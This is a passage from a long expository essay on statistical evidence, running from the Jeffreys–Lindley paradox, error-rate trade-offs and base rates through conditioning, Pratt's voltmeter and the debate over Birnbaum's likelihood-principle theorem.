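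Thirty events is also far too few for the new particle as described, and Demortier and Lyons would reject both hypotheses. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, likewise says that a physicist comparing two specific hypotheses would look at a p-value for each. In the example with 100 measurements, the same check shows that a true mean of 0.5 would produce an observed mean of 0.196 or less only about once in 850 studies. A true mean of about 0.2 would explain the data better than either hypothesis. The investigator may therefore be right to doubt the null, but rejecting it does not support 0.5.

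### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

A related conflict arises when the alternative covers a range of values. Some value in that range always fits the data at least as well as the null does, but the average fit over the whole range can still favour the null. Jeffreys described this conflict in the 1930s, and the British statistician Dennis Lindley called it a paradox in 1957. Cousins stresses that a test between two single values, such as 0 and 0.5, is not an example of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, because the Bayes factor is then just the likelihood ratio.

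Suppose that the prior for the mean under the alternative is a normal curve centred on the null value, with standard deviation τ. If individual measurements have standard deviation σ and the sample is large, then

Bayes factor for the null ≈ (τ√n/σ) × exp(−z²/2)

At z = 1.96, the last term is 0.147 at any sample size, while the first grows with the square root of n. If τ equals σ, the Bayes factor for the null is about 1.5 with 100 measurements, 15 with 10,000 and 150 with a million, although the p-value is 0.05 each time. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) notes that the Bayes factor grows without limit for almost any prior.

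This happens because z = 1.96 corresponds to a smaller effect as the sample grows. With a million measurements, the observed mean is only 0.002 standard deviations from zero. The alternative put most of its weight on effects hundreds of times larger, and the data rule out nearly all of them. The null made a much more precise prediction, and the observed mean was only slightly different from it.

Statisticians disagree about which method is at fault. The formula shows a weakness in the Bayes factor that M. S. Bartlett pointed out soon after Lindley's paper. Doubling τ doubles the support for the null, however much data there is. The Bayesian statistician José Bernardo finds the whole procedure hard to accept, because it will wrongly favour the null when the true effect is only a standard error or so from zero. David Cox suggested that if a test is worth doing, the serious alternatives are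 usually fairly close to the null. The prior should then become narrower as studies get larger, which would stop the Bayes factor from growing.

Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the paradox to using an exact null value to stand for a small range of acceptable ones, and so treats it as a conflict between statistical and practical significance. This is sensible for a medical trial, where nobody would care about an effect of 0.002 standard deviations. It works less well in physics. Cousins gives the example of the photon's mass, which physicists believe is exactly zero, and any departure from zero would be a major discovery. Demortier and Lyons found that replacing the exact null value with an interval removes the paradox only if the interval is much wider than the standard error and comparable in width to the range of alternatives.

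A strict threshold makes the paradox rarer. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only at five standard errors, or a one-sided p-value of about 3 in 10 million. Demortier and Lyons calculate that, at this threshold, the range of alternatives would have to be about 670,000 times the standard error before the Bayes factor stopped favouring the discovery.

### Letting alpha fall as the sample grows

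A defender of error rates can blame these conflicts on the habit of keeping alpha at 5%. Neyman and Pearson told investigators to balance the two kinds of error according to their consequences, and a fixed alpha can upset that balance. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) gives the example of a study planned for 20 observations, with a type I error rate of 5% and a type II error rate of 10%. If the investigator ends up with a much larger sample and keeps alpha at 5%, the type II error rate can fall to 0.00000026. The type I error rate is then almost 200,000 times the type II error rate, although the study was designed to make it half as large. With only ten observations, the type II error rate rises to 32%.

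The statistician Morris DeGroot argued in 1975 that it is more reasonable to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates:

a × (type I error rate) + b × (type II error rate)

Here a and b are weights for how much each error matters. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) traces the idea to Lindley and the American statistician Leonard Savage, and explains that the weights can reflect the losses the errors cause, the probabilities of the hypotheses, or both.

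The best rule under this approach follows from considering each possible result separately. If the investigator rejects the null after a certain result, that result adds a times its probability under the null to the total. If she does not reject, it adds b times its probability under the alternative. She keeps the total as low as possible by always choosing the smaller amount, which means rejecting when

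likelihood ratio for the alternative > a/b

Minimizing a weighted sum of the two error rates keeps the cut-off for the likelihood ratio the same at every sample size and lets alpha change. In the example with means of 0 and 0.5, an investigator who weights the errors equally rejects the null whenever the observed mean is above 0.25. Both error rates are 21% with ten measurements, 0.6% with 100 and 0.02% with 200. She would no longer reject the null after observing a mean of 0.196 in 100 measurements. *Adaptative significance levels in normal mean hypothesis testing* (2018) cites a general result that both error rates fall as the sample grows under a weighted sum, while usually only the type II error rate falls under a fixed alpha.

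How fast alpha should fall depends on the alternative. For the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, Demortier and Lyons consider dividing alpha by the square root of the sample size. An alpha of 1% for a single observation would become 0.1% for 100 observations and 0.01% for 10,000. In large samples, this comes close to requiring a constant Bayes factor. Alpha falls much more slowly than in the example with two fixed means, because an alternative that includes very small effects remains hard to tell apart from the null.

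With a stricter fixed threshold, the same problem would still arise, but at a larger sample size. Lew mentions a proposal to make 0.005 the default, but with more than 126 measurements in the same example, a result that just reached this level would favour the null over a mean of 0.5.

DeGroot's approach removes the conflict when there are two simple hypotheses by making the decision depend on the likelihood ratio, which is much of what critics of fixed thresholds want. The regulator may not like the result, since with equal weights on the two errors she would approve 21% of ineffective drugs tested in samples of ten. She could count a false approval as eight times as bad as missing an effective drug and require a likelihood ratio of 8. Her type I error rate would then be 1.8% with ten measurements and 0.2% with 100, but with ten she would approve only 30% of the drugs that work. She would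 also need to name a specific alternative and defend her weights, which a flat 5% rule doesn't require.

### How often strong evidence is misleading

Requiring a likelihood ratio of 8 does not rule out mistakes, because even strong evidence sometimes favours the wrong hypothesis. The biostatistician Jeffrey Blume (2008), in *Ruminations on Statistical Evidence*, separates three quantities that a theory of evidence needs:

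1. The strength of the evidence in the data.
2. The probability that a study design will produce weak or misleading evidence.
3. The probability that evidence already observed is misleading.

For followers of Royall, the likelihood ratio is the strength of the evidence. The probability that a design will produce misleading evidence is a global error rate, which an investigator can calculate before collecting any data. Royall thinks confusing these quantities lies behind the disputes about p-values, multiple comparisons and repeated looks at data.

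The limit of one study in 20 for a ratio of 20 is one case of a general upper limit on this probability. Suppose that an investigator will count a likelihood ratio of k or more as strong evidence for the alternative. Every result that qualifies is at least k times as probable under the alternative as under the null, so its probability under the null is at most 1/k of its probability under the alternative. Adding up all the qualifying results gives

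P(LR ≥ k | null) ≤ P(LR ≥ k | alternative)/k ≤ 1/k

where LR is the likelihood ratio and the last step holds because no probability can exceed 1. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions or the size of the sample. It does require the investigator to name both hypotheses in advance. In Royall's urns, the probability reaches the limit exactly. Five white balls in a row give a ratio of 32 for the all-white urn, and the chance of drawing them from the half-white urn is 1/32.

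The probability is usually much lower. With normally distributed data and two possible means that are d standard errors apart, the likelihood ratio for the higher mean is exp(dz − d²/2). It reaches k when z is at least (ln k)/d + d/2. If the null is true, z follows a standard normal distribution, so

P(LR ≥ k | null) = Φ(−(ln k)/d − d/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below x. When the two means are very close together, strong evidence for either is nearly impossible. When they are very far apart, data from one almost never look like data from the other. The worst case is in between, at d = √(2 ln k), where the probability is Φ(−√(2 ln k)). This is about 0.021 for a ratio of 8 and 0.004 for a ratio of 32, compared with general limits of 0.125 and 0.031. Baskurt and Strug (2016), in *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary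 data*, describe Royall's proof that the same maximum holds approximately for many other models when samples are large. They extend it to genetic studies of families, where relatives' results are correlated.

In the example with means of 0 and 0.5, an investigator who requires a ratio of 8 would get these results if the null were true:

| Measurements | Strong evidence for the null | Weak evidence | Misleading evidence |
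|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 68% | 1.8% |
| 17 | 51% | 47% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 88% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

As the sample grows, misleading evidence at first becomes slightly more common, because the smallest samples rarely produce strong evidence of any kind. Its probability then falls and eventually approaches zero. By contrast, an investigator who keeps alpha at 5% will reject 5% of true null hypotheses however large her samples are. Dennis and colleagues consider this the central difficulty with hypothesis tests, because it means a test can never build up evidence for the null. They add that if neither model is correct, the true type I error rate of a test can rise towards 100% as the sample grows. A comparison of likelihoods will still favour the model closer to the truth more and more reliably.

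An investigator might choose the alternative after seeing the data. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Blume and Choi, 2017) calculates how often this would mislead her. If she analyses the data once, at the end of the study, and considers every alternative on one side of a true null, the chance that at least one of them will have a likelihood at least k times the null's is about Φ(−√(2 ln k)). This is the same 2.1% for a ratio of 8, and considering both sides doubles it. The 1/k limit for an alternative named in advance holds even if she checks the data after every observation.

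These probabilities describe study designs, and Royall thought investigators should use them only for planning. When a study produces a likelihood ratio of 8, the chance that it has misled its readers also depends on how plausible the hypotheses were before the study, so that chance is not simply 2.1%.

### How many rejections are false

Suppose that the regulator reviews 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. With a power of 80%, 80 of these pass. With an alpha of 5%, 45 of the 900 ineffective drugs also pass. Of the 125 drugs that she approves, 45 do nothing, so 36% of her approvals are mistakes. In general,

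share of rejections that are false = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]

where α is the type I error rate and π is the base rate, the proportion of tested effects that are real. If half the drugs worked, only 6% of approvals would be mistakes. If one in 100 worked, 86% would be. Low power also raises the share, because fewer of the effective drugs pass. With a base rate of 10% and a power of 20%, 69% of approvals would be mistakes. Alpha is 5% in every case, so it cannot be the probability that a particular rejection is false.

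Even the 36% is an average over all rejections, and the probability that a given rejection is false can be very different. Take the earlier test with 100 measurements, and again suppose that one effect in ten is real, with a mean of 0.5. Overall, 31% of rejections are false. But at z = 1.96, the odds in favour of the null are 9 × 14.9, or about 134 to 1, so that rejection is over 99% likely to be false. The probability that observed evidence is misleading depends on the likelihood ratio for the actual result and the base rate.

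### Whether error-rate methods commit the base-rate fallacy

Philosophers of statistics have also long argued about base rates, a debate Dethier (2025) reviews in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they confuse the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. In Dethier's example, which is much like Royall's diagnostic test, one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test is wrong for 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. A randomly chosen person who tests positive then has only about a 1.9% chance of being ill.

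In 1997, the philosopher Colin Howson used an example of this kind to argue that error-rate methods are "demonstrably unsound". Suppose the null hypothesis is that the person is healthy. Healthy people test positive only 5% of the time, so a standard test would reject the null and conclude that she is ill. Anyone who reasoned this way would be wrong about nearly everyone who tested positive.

Mayo replied that no competent frequentist would use a hypothesis test here. The person is drawn at random from a population where the frequency of the disease is known, so a frequentist can apply Bayes' rule. Hypothesis tests are for questions where no such frequency exists, such as whether a law of nature holds. Howson objected that probability theory contains no such distinction, and that the example meets the formal conditions for a good test. Dethier sides with Mayo. He finds the same restriction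 in Fisher, Neyman, Pearson and modern textbooks, and he argues that the results a method would give outside its proper domain do not count against it.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein argued more carefully that even if error-rate methods involve no fallacy, they do not measure how probable a hypothesis is. Without that probability, he saw no good reason to believe a hypothesis just because it had passed a severe test. Mayo answered that scientists want to know how thoroughly a hypothesis has been tested, which is different from how probable it is.

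Dethier supports her with an example about knowledge. John buys a lottery ticket and decides to throw it away if more than 10,000 tickets have been sold. If he throws it away, he is almost certainly right that it is a loser. But he would have thrown away the winning ticket too, since the number of tickets sold does not depend on whether his will win. Many philosophers would say that he does not know that he has lost, because his belief does not depend on whether it is true. Error rates measure this kind of dependence, and John's method has terrible error rates. The example makes a good case that we want more than a high probability, but it does not show that we can do without one. A patient with a positive test would surely want to know about the 1.9%.

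Mayo also used base rates to criticize the Bayesians. In Dethier's version of her example, Isaac comes from a poor town where only one resident in 1,000 is ready for college. He passes a readiness test with error rates of 5%. A Bayesian who uses the town's figure as the prior will still give him only about a 2% chance of being ready, so he had almost no reason to take the test. Mayo objects that the figure describes Isaac's neighbours and not Isaac. Dethier also finds the Bayesian conclusion troubling, especially since where people live in the United States often reflects a history of racial segregation. But he doubts that the example would persuade a committed Bayesian, who can reply that a bad prior leads to a bad conclusion just as a false premise does in logic. He concludes that base-rate examples cannot settle the wider dispute, and that philosophers should stop accusing classical statistics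 of the base-rate fallacy.

He seems right about the theory, but many users of the theory do commit the fallacy, as Goodman's physicians did. Mayo's defence also has a drawback. If frequentists may use a base rate only when the hypothesis is a random draw from a known population, they cannot calculate the probability that the observed evidence is misleading for most scientific hypotheses. Bayesians can always calculate it, but only from a prior that others may have good reason to reject.

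## When an overall error rate averages over unlike cases

An investigator who knows that z was 1.96 has no reason to rely on an average over every result beyond 1.96. Error rates can also average over the circumstances of a measurement, such as which of two instruments was used. If the investigator knows those circumstances, she again has to decide whether the average applies to her result.

### Two instruments and a coin

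Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, imagined an investigator who tosses a fair coin to choose between a precise instrument and an imprecise one. Suppose readings from both follow a normal curve centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 1 for the precise instrument and 10 for the imprecise one. The investigator reports the reading plus or minus 16.4, whichever instrument she uses. With the precise instrument, this interval practically always contains the true value, because it misses only when the reading is off by more than 16 standard deviations. With the imprecise one, it contains the true value about 90% of the time. Averaged over both instruments, it contains the true value about 95% of the time.

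Now suppose the coin toss has selected the imprecise instrument. The 95% still correctly describes the procedure, but half of the uses it averages over involve the other instrument, which did not take this reading. The 90% is the right figure for judging how far to trust the reading.

Rougier (2017), in *Principles for Statistical Inference*, replaces the coin with a busy laboratory, where other people are using the accurate instrument 80% of the time. If the two instruments' standard deviations stay the same, the overall coverage of an interval of plus or minus 16.4 would be 92%. That figure would change whenever the other users changed their timetable, even though both instruments would work as well as before.

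Significance tests have the same problem. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the true value is 0, and the imprecise instrument gives a reading of 17. That is 1.7 standard deviations from 0, so the two-sided p-value for this instrument is 0.09. The same reading from the precise instrument would have a p-value of nearly zero. The p-value for the whole procedure, including the coin toss, is the average of the two, or 0.045. The investigator could call her result significant at the 5% level because of an instrument she did not use. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014) quotes Cox's objection that the chance of having sampled a different distribution "seems irrelevant to the interpretation of an observation" whose source we know.

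The average still has some merit. The table compares three ways of getting intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time overall.

| Method | Precise instrument | Imprecise instrument | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same margin for both | ±16.4 (practically 100%) | ±16.4 (90%) | 16.4 |
| 95% for each instrument | ±1.96 (95%) | ±19.6 (95%) | 10.8 |
| Smallest average margin | ±2.7 (99.4%) | ±16.8 (90.6%) | 9.7 |

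The last method gives the shortest intervals on average. It allows more misses with the imprecise instrument, where a narrower interval saves a lot of width, and offsets them with fewer misses with the precise one, where extra coverage adds little width. Neyman and Pearson's theory doesn't rule it out. Mayo quotes a standard textbook by Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano, which leaves the choice between overall and separate error rates to "the context". A company that sells thousands of readings under a single guarantee might reasonably choose the smallest average margin, but a customer who knows that her reading came from the imprecise instrument would want to know about the 90.6%.

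Cox was a frequentist and did not intend the example as an argument against error rates. *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2025), a post on Mayo's blog, presents it as a warning against caring only about long-run performance. Error rates refer to hypothetical repetitions, but "not just any repetitions will do". Mayo and Cox likewise require the repetitions to be as relevant as feasible to the case at hand. Cox's rule for this example is that an investigator who knows which instrument took the reading should use that instrument's error rates.

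### Two readings that may agree

The data can also reveal which kind of case the investigator has. Suppose that every reading of an unknown number is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chance. She takes two readings. If they differ, she reports their mean, and if they agree, she reports the first reading minus 1. When the true number is 10, there are four equally probable pairs:

| Readings | Estimate | Correct? |
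|---|---|---|
| 9 and 11 | 10 | Yes |
| 11 and 9 | 10 | Yes |
| 11 and 11 | 10 | Yes |
| 9 and 9 | 8 | No |

Her method is right 75% of the time, whatever the true number is, but this figure does not describe any case she could face. If the readings differ, one must be too high and the other too low, so their mean is right 100% of the time. If they agree, both are too high or both are too low, and her estimate is right 50% of the time. *Cox’s (1958) weighing machine example* (2017) gets the same three percentages with two scales, one always right and the other right half the time.

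The error rate within each group of cases matches the local evidence, but the overall 75% does not. Two readings of 11 are as probable if the true number is 10 as if it is 12, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data favour neither. Readings of 9 and 11 are possible only if the number is 10.

### Choosing the relevant repetitions

Conditioning means calculating an error rate only from repetitions that share some feature with the actual data. The idea goes back to Fisher. *There is Individualized Treatment. Why Not Individualized Inference?* (Liu and Meng, 2015) describes how he looked for the right "reference set" of repetitions and used "recognizable subsets" to judge whether he had found it. A recognizable subset is a group of repetitions that an investigator can identify from her data and whose error rate differs from the overall one. If her case belongs to such a group, the overall rate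 is the wrong one for her. Pairs of readings that agree and readings from the imprecise instrument are both recognizable subsets.

In both examples, the feature that identifies the subset has a known probability that is the same whatever the true value is. The coin lands heads half the time, and the two readings agree half the time. Such a feature is called an ancillary statistic. It shows how precise the data are but carries no information about the true value on its own. Sample size is often ancillary, and hardly anyone would judge an average of ten measurements by the error rate of studies with a thousand. Liu and Meng give a less obvious example, a randomised trial in which 80% of the women happen to receive treatment A. The imbalance makes it harder to separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of sex. Including better-balanced repetitions in the error rate would therefore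 make the result look more precise than it is.

Conditioning on ancillary statistics does not solve every case, because sometimes there is no useful one. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, give an example equivalent to a faulty display. The true value lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.3, the display shows 0.3 with a probability of 70% and shows 0 otherwise. The higher the true value, the more probable a false zero. Anyone who sees a number other than 0 knows that it is correct. But the chance of seeing such a number depends on the true value, so whether one appears is not an ancillary statistic. A rule that allows conditioning only on ancillary statistics would therefore require the investigator to ignore her knowledge that the number is correct.

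There can also be too many. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, constructs an experiment with two measurements, each of which comes out as 1 or 2:

| First and second measurement | Probability under hypothesis A | Probability under hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2/12 | 1/12 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/12 | 3/12 |
| 2 and 1 | 4/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 and 2 | 4/12 | 3/12 |

The first measurement is 1 with probability 4/12 under both hypotheses, and the second is 1 with probability 6/12 under both, so each is ancillary. Suppose both come out as 1, and the investigator picks hypothesis A because it makes this result twice as probable as B does. She wants to know how often her method, picking the hypothesis that makes the data more probable, is right. Among repetitions in which the first measurement is 1, it is right 1/2 of the time if A is true and 3/4 of the time if B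 is true. Among repetitions in which the second measurement is 1, the figures are 1/3 and 5/6. She cannot condition on both measurements, since together they are the whole data set. The likelihood ratio is 2 whichever measurement she conditions on, but the error rates differ, and Peña and Berger know of no general rule for choosing between ancillary statistics.

### Pratt's voltmeter

One solution is to stop considering hypothetical repetitions of the experiment. The American statistician John Pratt argued for this in 1962 with a story about an engineer who measures the voltage of a sample of electron tubes. The readings range from 75 to 99 volts, with a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of 4. A statistician calculates a confidence interval for the mean of all such tubes, then visits the laboratory and notices that the voltmeter goes up only to 100. Because it would have shown any higher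 voltage as 100, he needs a new analysis that allows for this, even though the limit affected none of the readings.

The engineer reassures the statistician that he had a second meter with a higher range, which he would have used for any tube above 100 volts, so the original analysis is valid after all. The next day, the engineer telephones to say that the second meter was broken on the day of the experiment. The statistician asks whether he would have waited for a repair. The engineer says no, and the statistician tells him that the data need a new analysis. The engineer is astonished, since he never needed the second meter and all his readings are the same as they would have been if it had worked.

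With these figures, only about one tube in 1,700 would exceed 100 volts, so the two analyses would give nearly the same interval. A frequentist could fairly call the difference too small to worry about, but the objection is to there being any difference, and Cox's rule does not remove the difference. The rule restricts the repetitions to the experiment the engineer actually performed, which that day had no working second meter. The probability of the observed voltages is the same in both cases for every possible mean. Pratt (1977), in *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'*, still held that conclusions should depend on the likelihood function alone and "not on what else might have happened".

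### Birnbaum's theorem

Pratt told his story in a discussion of a paper by another American statistician, Allan Birnbaum. Birnbaum had argued that anyone who accepts Cox's rule has to accept Pratt's conclusion as well. His theorem connects three principles about when two results carry the same evidence:

- The weak conditionality principle is Cox's rule for cases in which a coin toss picks one of two experiments. The result carries the same evidence as if the investigator had performed that experiment without tossing a coin.
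- The sufficiency principle applies to two results of a single experiment. They carry the same evidence if the difference between them is uninformative about the hypotheses. For example, if six patients respond independently and with the same chance, it does not matter which of them did better on treatment B.
- The likelihood principle applies even to results of different experiments. They carry the same evidence if their likelihood functions are proportional, which means that they give the same likelihood ratio for every pair of hypotheses.

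Goodman's two investigators are a good test of these principles. Both saw A win five times and then B win once, but one had planned to study six patients and the other had planned to stop at B's first win. If θ is the chance that A wins with any one patient, the probability of the result is 6θ⁵(1 − θ) under the first plan and θ⁵(1 − θ) under the second. The first probability is always six times the second, so by the likelihood principle the two investigators have the same evidence, even though their p-values are 0.11 and 0.03.

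Applied to this case, Birnbaum's proof has three steps:

1. Imagine that a coin toss had decided which plan to follow. By conditionality, "heads, then five wins in six" carries the same evidence as the result of the investigator with the fixed plan. In the same way, "tails, then five wins and a loss" carries the same evidence as her colleague's result.
2. In the combined experiment, the outcome with heads is six times as probable as the outcome with tails, whatever θ is. Someone who knew only that one of the two had happened would learn nothing about θ by finding out which. By sufficiency, the two outcomes carry the same evidence.
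3. It follows that the two investigators' results carry the same evidence too.

Rougier gives a simpler version of the proof, using a biased coin that picks the fixed plan with probability 1/7 and the other plan with probability 6/7. Each outcome then has probability (6/7)θ⁵(1 − θ). Instead of sufficiency, he needs only the principle that two outcomes of one experiment carry the same evidence if they are equally probable under every hypothesis. This principle follows from assuming that the labels on the outcomes do not matter. Rougier finds all his premises self-evident and thinks that rejecting the conclusion would take "an ad hoc abandonment of logic".

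If Birnbaum was right, evidence cannot depend on results that did not occur. This would rule out p-values and confidence levels as measures of evidence and make the rule for stopping an experiment irrelevant. But as Mayo points out, the likelihood principle assumes that the statistical model is correct, so one can still use a p-value to check the model.

Leonard Savage called Birnbaum's paper "a landmark in statistics", but Birnbaum soon rejected the likelihood principle. Mayo quotes his explanation that the principle allows no useful control over the probability of misinterpreting the data. By 1975 he was calling it a "monster", and he blamed his decision to treat conditionality as an unqualified equivalence. He eventually accepted the likelihood principle only for comparing two simple hypotheses chosen in advance.

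### Disputes over the proof

Evans objects to joining the links into a chain. Two things can each be related to a third without being related to each other. For example, 2 and 6 have a common factor, and so do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not. His experiment with two ancillary statistics shows that conditioning can work like this. Conditioning on the first measurement connects the full experiment to one smaller experiment, and conditioning on the second connects it to another, but conditioning does not connect the two smaller experiments directly. Evans concludes that Birnbaum must also assume that sameness of evidence carries over from link to link. With that assumption, the likelihood principle follows from conditionality alone, provided that conditionality covers every ancillary statistic. But frequentists would then have to accept that the choice between ancillary statistics makes no difference,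 and Evans doubts that many would.

Peña and Berger reply that the extra assumption was there from the start. Birnbaum described the evidence from a result as a single thing, so if the first result has the same evidence as the second, and the second has the same evidence as the third, then the first must have the same evidence as the third. They add that Birnbaum needs conditionality only when a coin toss chooses between experiments. This weaker principle does not connect the two smaller experiments in Evans's example, and the proof does need sufficiency when it uses this principle.

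In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) have since verified both Evans's results and a version of Birnbaum's theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They find that the chain follows automatically once each result has a single value for its evidence. Whether conditionality should be an equality remains open. Some statisticians think that conditioning improves an assessment of the evidence, in which case the assessments before and after it are not equivalent.

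Mayo's objection is similar. She reads Cox's rule as a requirement to use the error rates of the experiment actually performed, not those of the combined one. In the combined experiment with a fair coin, both outcomes have a p-value of 0.07, the average of 0.11 and 0.03, so they are equivalent there, as sufficiency requires. But Cox's rule forbids using this average, so an investigator who follows it will report 0.11 after heads and 0.03 after tails. Mayo argues that the proof works only by treating the average and the separate p-values as the same, which Cox's rule does not allow. On her account, a frequentist can accept sufficiency and Cox's rule and still reject the likelihood principle.

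In *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid replied that the theorem is logically sound and that Mayo had confused Birnbaum's conditionality principle with Cox's. Peña and Berger say that Mayo differs from Birnbaum in her version of sufficiency. She applies sufficiency to the output of a statistical method, here 0.07, but applies conditionality to the conclusion the investigator draws. Birnbaum applied both to the conclusion. By his standard, someone who reports 0.11 after heads and 0.03 after tails violates sufficiency, because she draws different conclusions from two outcomes of one experiment even though the difference between those outcomes is uninformative about θ.

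The theorem therefore seems to be valid, but a frequentist can still reject a premise. Someone who thinks that evidence depends on the sampling plan will think the result of the coin toss matters, because it decides which plan applies. Applying sufficiency to Birnbaum's combined experiment means discarding that result, which Cox's rule requires the investigator to use, even though sufficiency seems harmless in the example of the six patients. Evans and two colleagues objected to this in 1986. The statistician James Durbin had already proposed in 1970 that investigators should condition only on ancillary statistics that can still be computed after the data are reduced to a sufficient statistic. The result of Birnbaum's coin toss cannot be recovered after that reduction, so this restriction blocks the proof.

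The philosopher Greg Gandenberger designed another proof to get around such restrictions, but in the same paper, *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* (Gandenberger), he urges caution about using proofs of this kind against frequentist methods. His contribution to *U-PHIL* (Gandenberger and Hennig, 2013), a pair of guest posts on Mayo's blog, suggests that frequentists should respond by granting that results with the same likelihood function are equivalent as evidence, while still defending their methods because they control long-run error rates. This is a good defence of error rates as a guide to action, but it is not available to someone who, like Mayo, also wants them to measure evidence.

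### Relevance and robustness

Even without settling the dispute over Birnbaum, investigators have to decide how closely the repetitions should match their own case. Liu and Meng compare this to a doctor choosing a treatment for Mr Payne, who is 50, weighs 200 pounds and exercises once a month. She can look at how all the patients in a clinical trial responded, but many of them are nothing like him. If she looks only at patients who match him in every respect, there may be too few to learn from.

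Suppose the trial had 400 patients, only four of them match Mr Payne, and individual responses vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average response of all 400 has a standard error of 0.5, and the average of the four has a standard error of 5. On average, using the four gives a better prediction only if patients like Mr Payne differ from the typical patient by more than about 5 points. Below that, the loss of precision outweighs the gain in relevance.

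A statistician can simulate as many matching repetitions as she likes, but the simulations depend on assumptions, and a closer match can make the answer depend on assumptions she has no good way to check. Liu and Meng describe this as a trade-off between relevance and robustness. Matching on an ancillary statistic usually sacrifices little robustness, because the statistic's probabilities do not depend on the unknown quantity, but matching on the reading itself can sacrifice a lot. A manufacturer can state how large a scale's errors usually are without knowing what anyone will weigh on it. To work out the usual error when the scale shows 12 kilograms, however, the manufacturer would need to know which weights are plausible. For example, if the object is known to weigh less than 10 kilograms, the error must be more than 2.

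They apply this to a test with two simple hypotheses, in which both error rates are 5%. The investigator gets p = 0.049 and rejects the null, although the data favour it by about 2.6 to 1. Over all repetitions, her test is wrong 5% of the time, and this does not depend on how often the null is true. If she considers only repetitions with exactly her p-value, the figure becomes relevant to her result but depends heavily on the base rate:

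| Share of tested effects that are real | Share of all decisions that are wrong | Share of rejections at p = 0.049 that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 96% |
| 50% | 5% | 72% |
| 90% | 5% | 23% |

Liu and Meng see Bayesian inference as complete matching and the standard frequentist approach as no matching. They recommend partial matching, such as using repetitions in which the evidence is about as strong as in the actual data. In their example, nearly every reasonable degree of matching gives a plausible range of error rates entirely above 5%, so the investigator can be confident that 5% is too low, even if she cannot tell by how much. Liu and Meng admit, however, that nobody knows how much matching is right in general.

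### Error rates that depend on the evidence

The American statistician Jack Kiefer tried to build such matching into the theory of error rates in the 1970s. He distinguished "lucky" from "unlucky" data, and proposed that investigators divide the possible results into groups in advance and report the error rate for the group that contains the actual result. In 1994, James Berger, Lawrence Brown and Robert Wolpert developed a version for tests of two simple hypotheses. Their version groups results that provide equally strong evidence, whichever hypothesis they favor.

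The earlier example with possible means of 0 and 0.5 shows how this works. With 100 measurements and equal weights on the two errors, the cut-off was an observed mean of 0.25 and each error rate was 0.6%. An observed mean of 0.30 favours the alternative by about 12 to 1, and a mean of 0.20 favours the null by the same amount. If the null is true, 0.20 is therefore 12 times as probable as 0.30. Among studies that produce one or the other, she wrongly rejects the null about once in 13 times. If the alternative is true, she wrongly keeps the null equally often. In general,

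conditional error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + likelihood ratio for the hypothesis she chooses)

| Observed mean | Decision | Likelihood ratio for the chosen hypothesis | Overall error rate | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Keep the null | 12 | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.26 | Reject the null | 1.6 | 0.6% | 38% |
| 0.30 | Reject the null | 12 | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.40 | Reject the null | 1,800 | 0.6% | 0.06% |

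The conditional figures are still genuine error rates. The investigator would be wrong in about 7.6% of all her studies with a ratio of 12 in either direction, whatever mixture of true and false null hypotheses she tested. Averaged over all possible results, the conditional rates equal the overall 0.6%, but unlike the overall rate, they also reflect the strength of the evidence. Pratt describes the extreme case, an observation exactly halfway between two hypotheses that are five standard errors apart. The experiment was very powerful, but by bad luck its outcome was useless for telling the hypotheses apart. An observed mean of 0.25 would be such an outcome here, with a conditional error rate of 50%.

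This comes close to providing a single number that is both an error rate and a measure of evidence, but it has drawbacks. As under DeGroot's approach, the investigator can no longer hold alpha at 5%, and she has to name a specific alternative. If the alternative covers a range of values, her conditional error rate depends on a prior, as a Bayes factor does.

The formula also assumes that every result has a counterpart that favours the other hypothesis just as strongly. In less symmetrical problems, some results may have no counterpart, and Berger, Brown and Wolpert's test then includes a range of results for which the investigator makes no decision.

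The error rate also depends on how she groups the results. Kiefer's approach would allow her to put all observed means between 0.20 and 0.30 into one group of weak results. An observed mean of 0.29 would then have an error rate of 23%, compared with 12% if she grouped it only with results of exactly the same strength. Both rates are correct for their groups. The finer grouping is more relevant to her result, but frequentist theory does not require her to use it.

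The conditional error rate is also not the probability that a particular rejection is false. At an observed mean of 0.30, the two are equal only if the hypotheses were equally probable beforehand. If only one tested effect in ten is real, 42% of rejections at this value are false, even though the conditional error rate is still 7.6%.

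## When data collection stops because the data look good

The error rates discussed so far mostly assume that the investigator fixed her sample size in advance. In a laboratory, she often looks at the results before deciding whether to collect more data. Lew describes a pharmacologist who compares a treated group with a control group, with five observations in each, and gets p = 0.07. She decides that more data would help and adds five observations to each group. The pooled data give p = 0.002.

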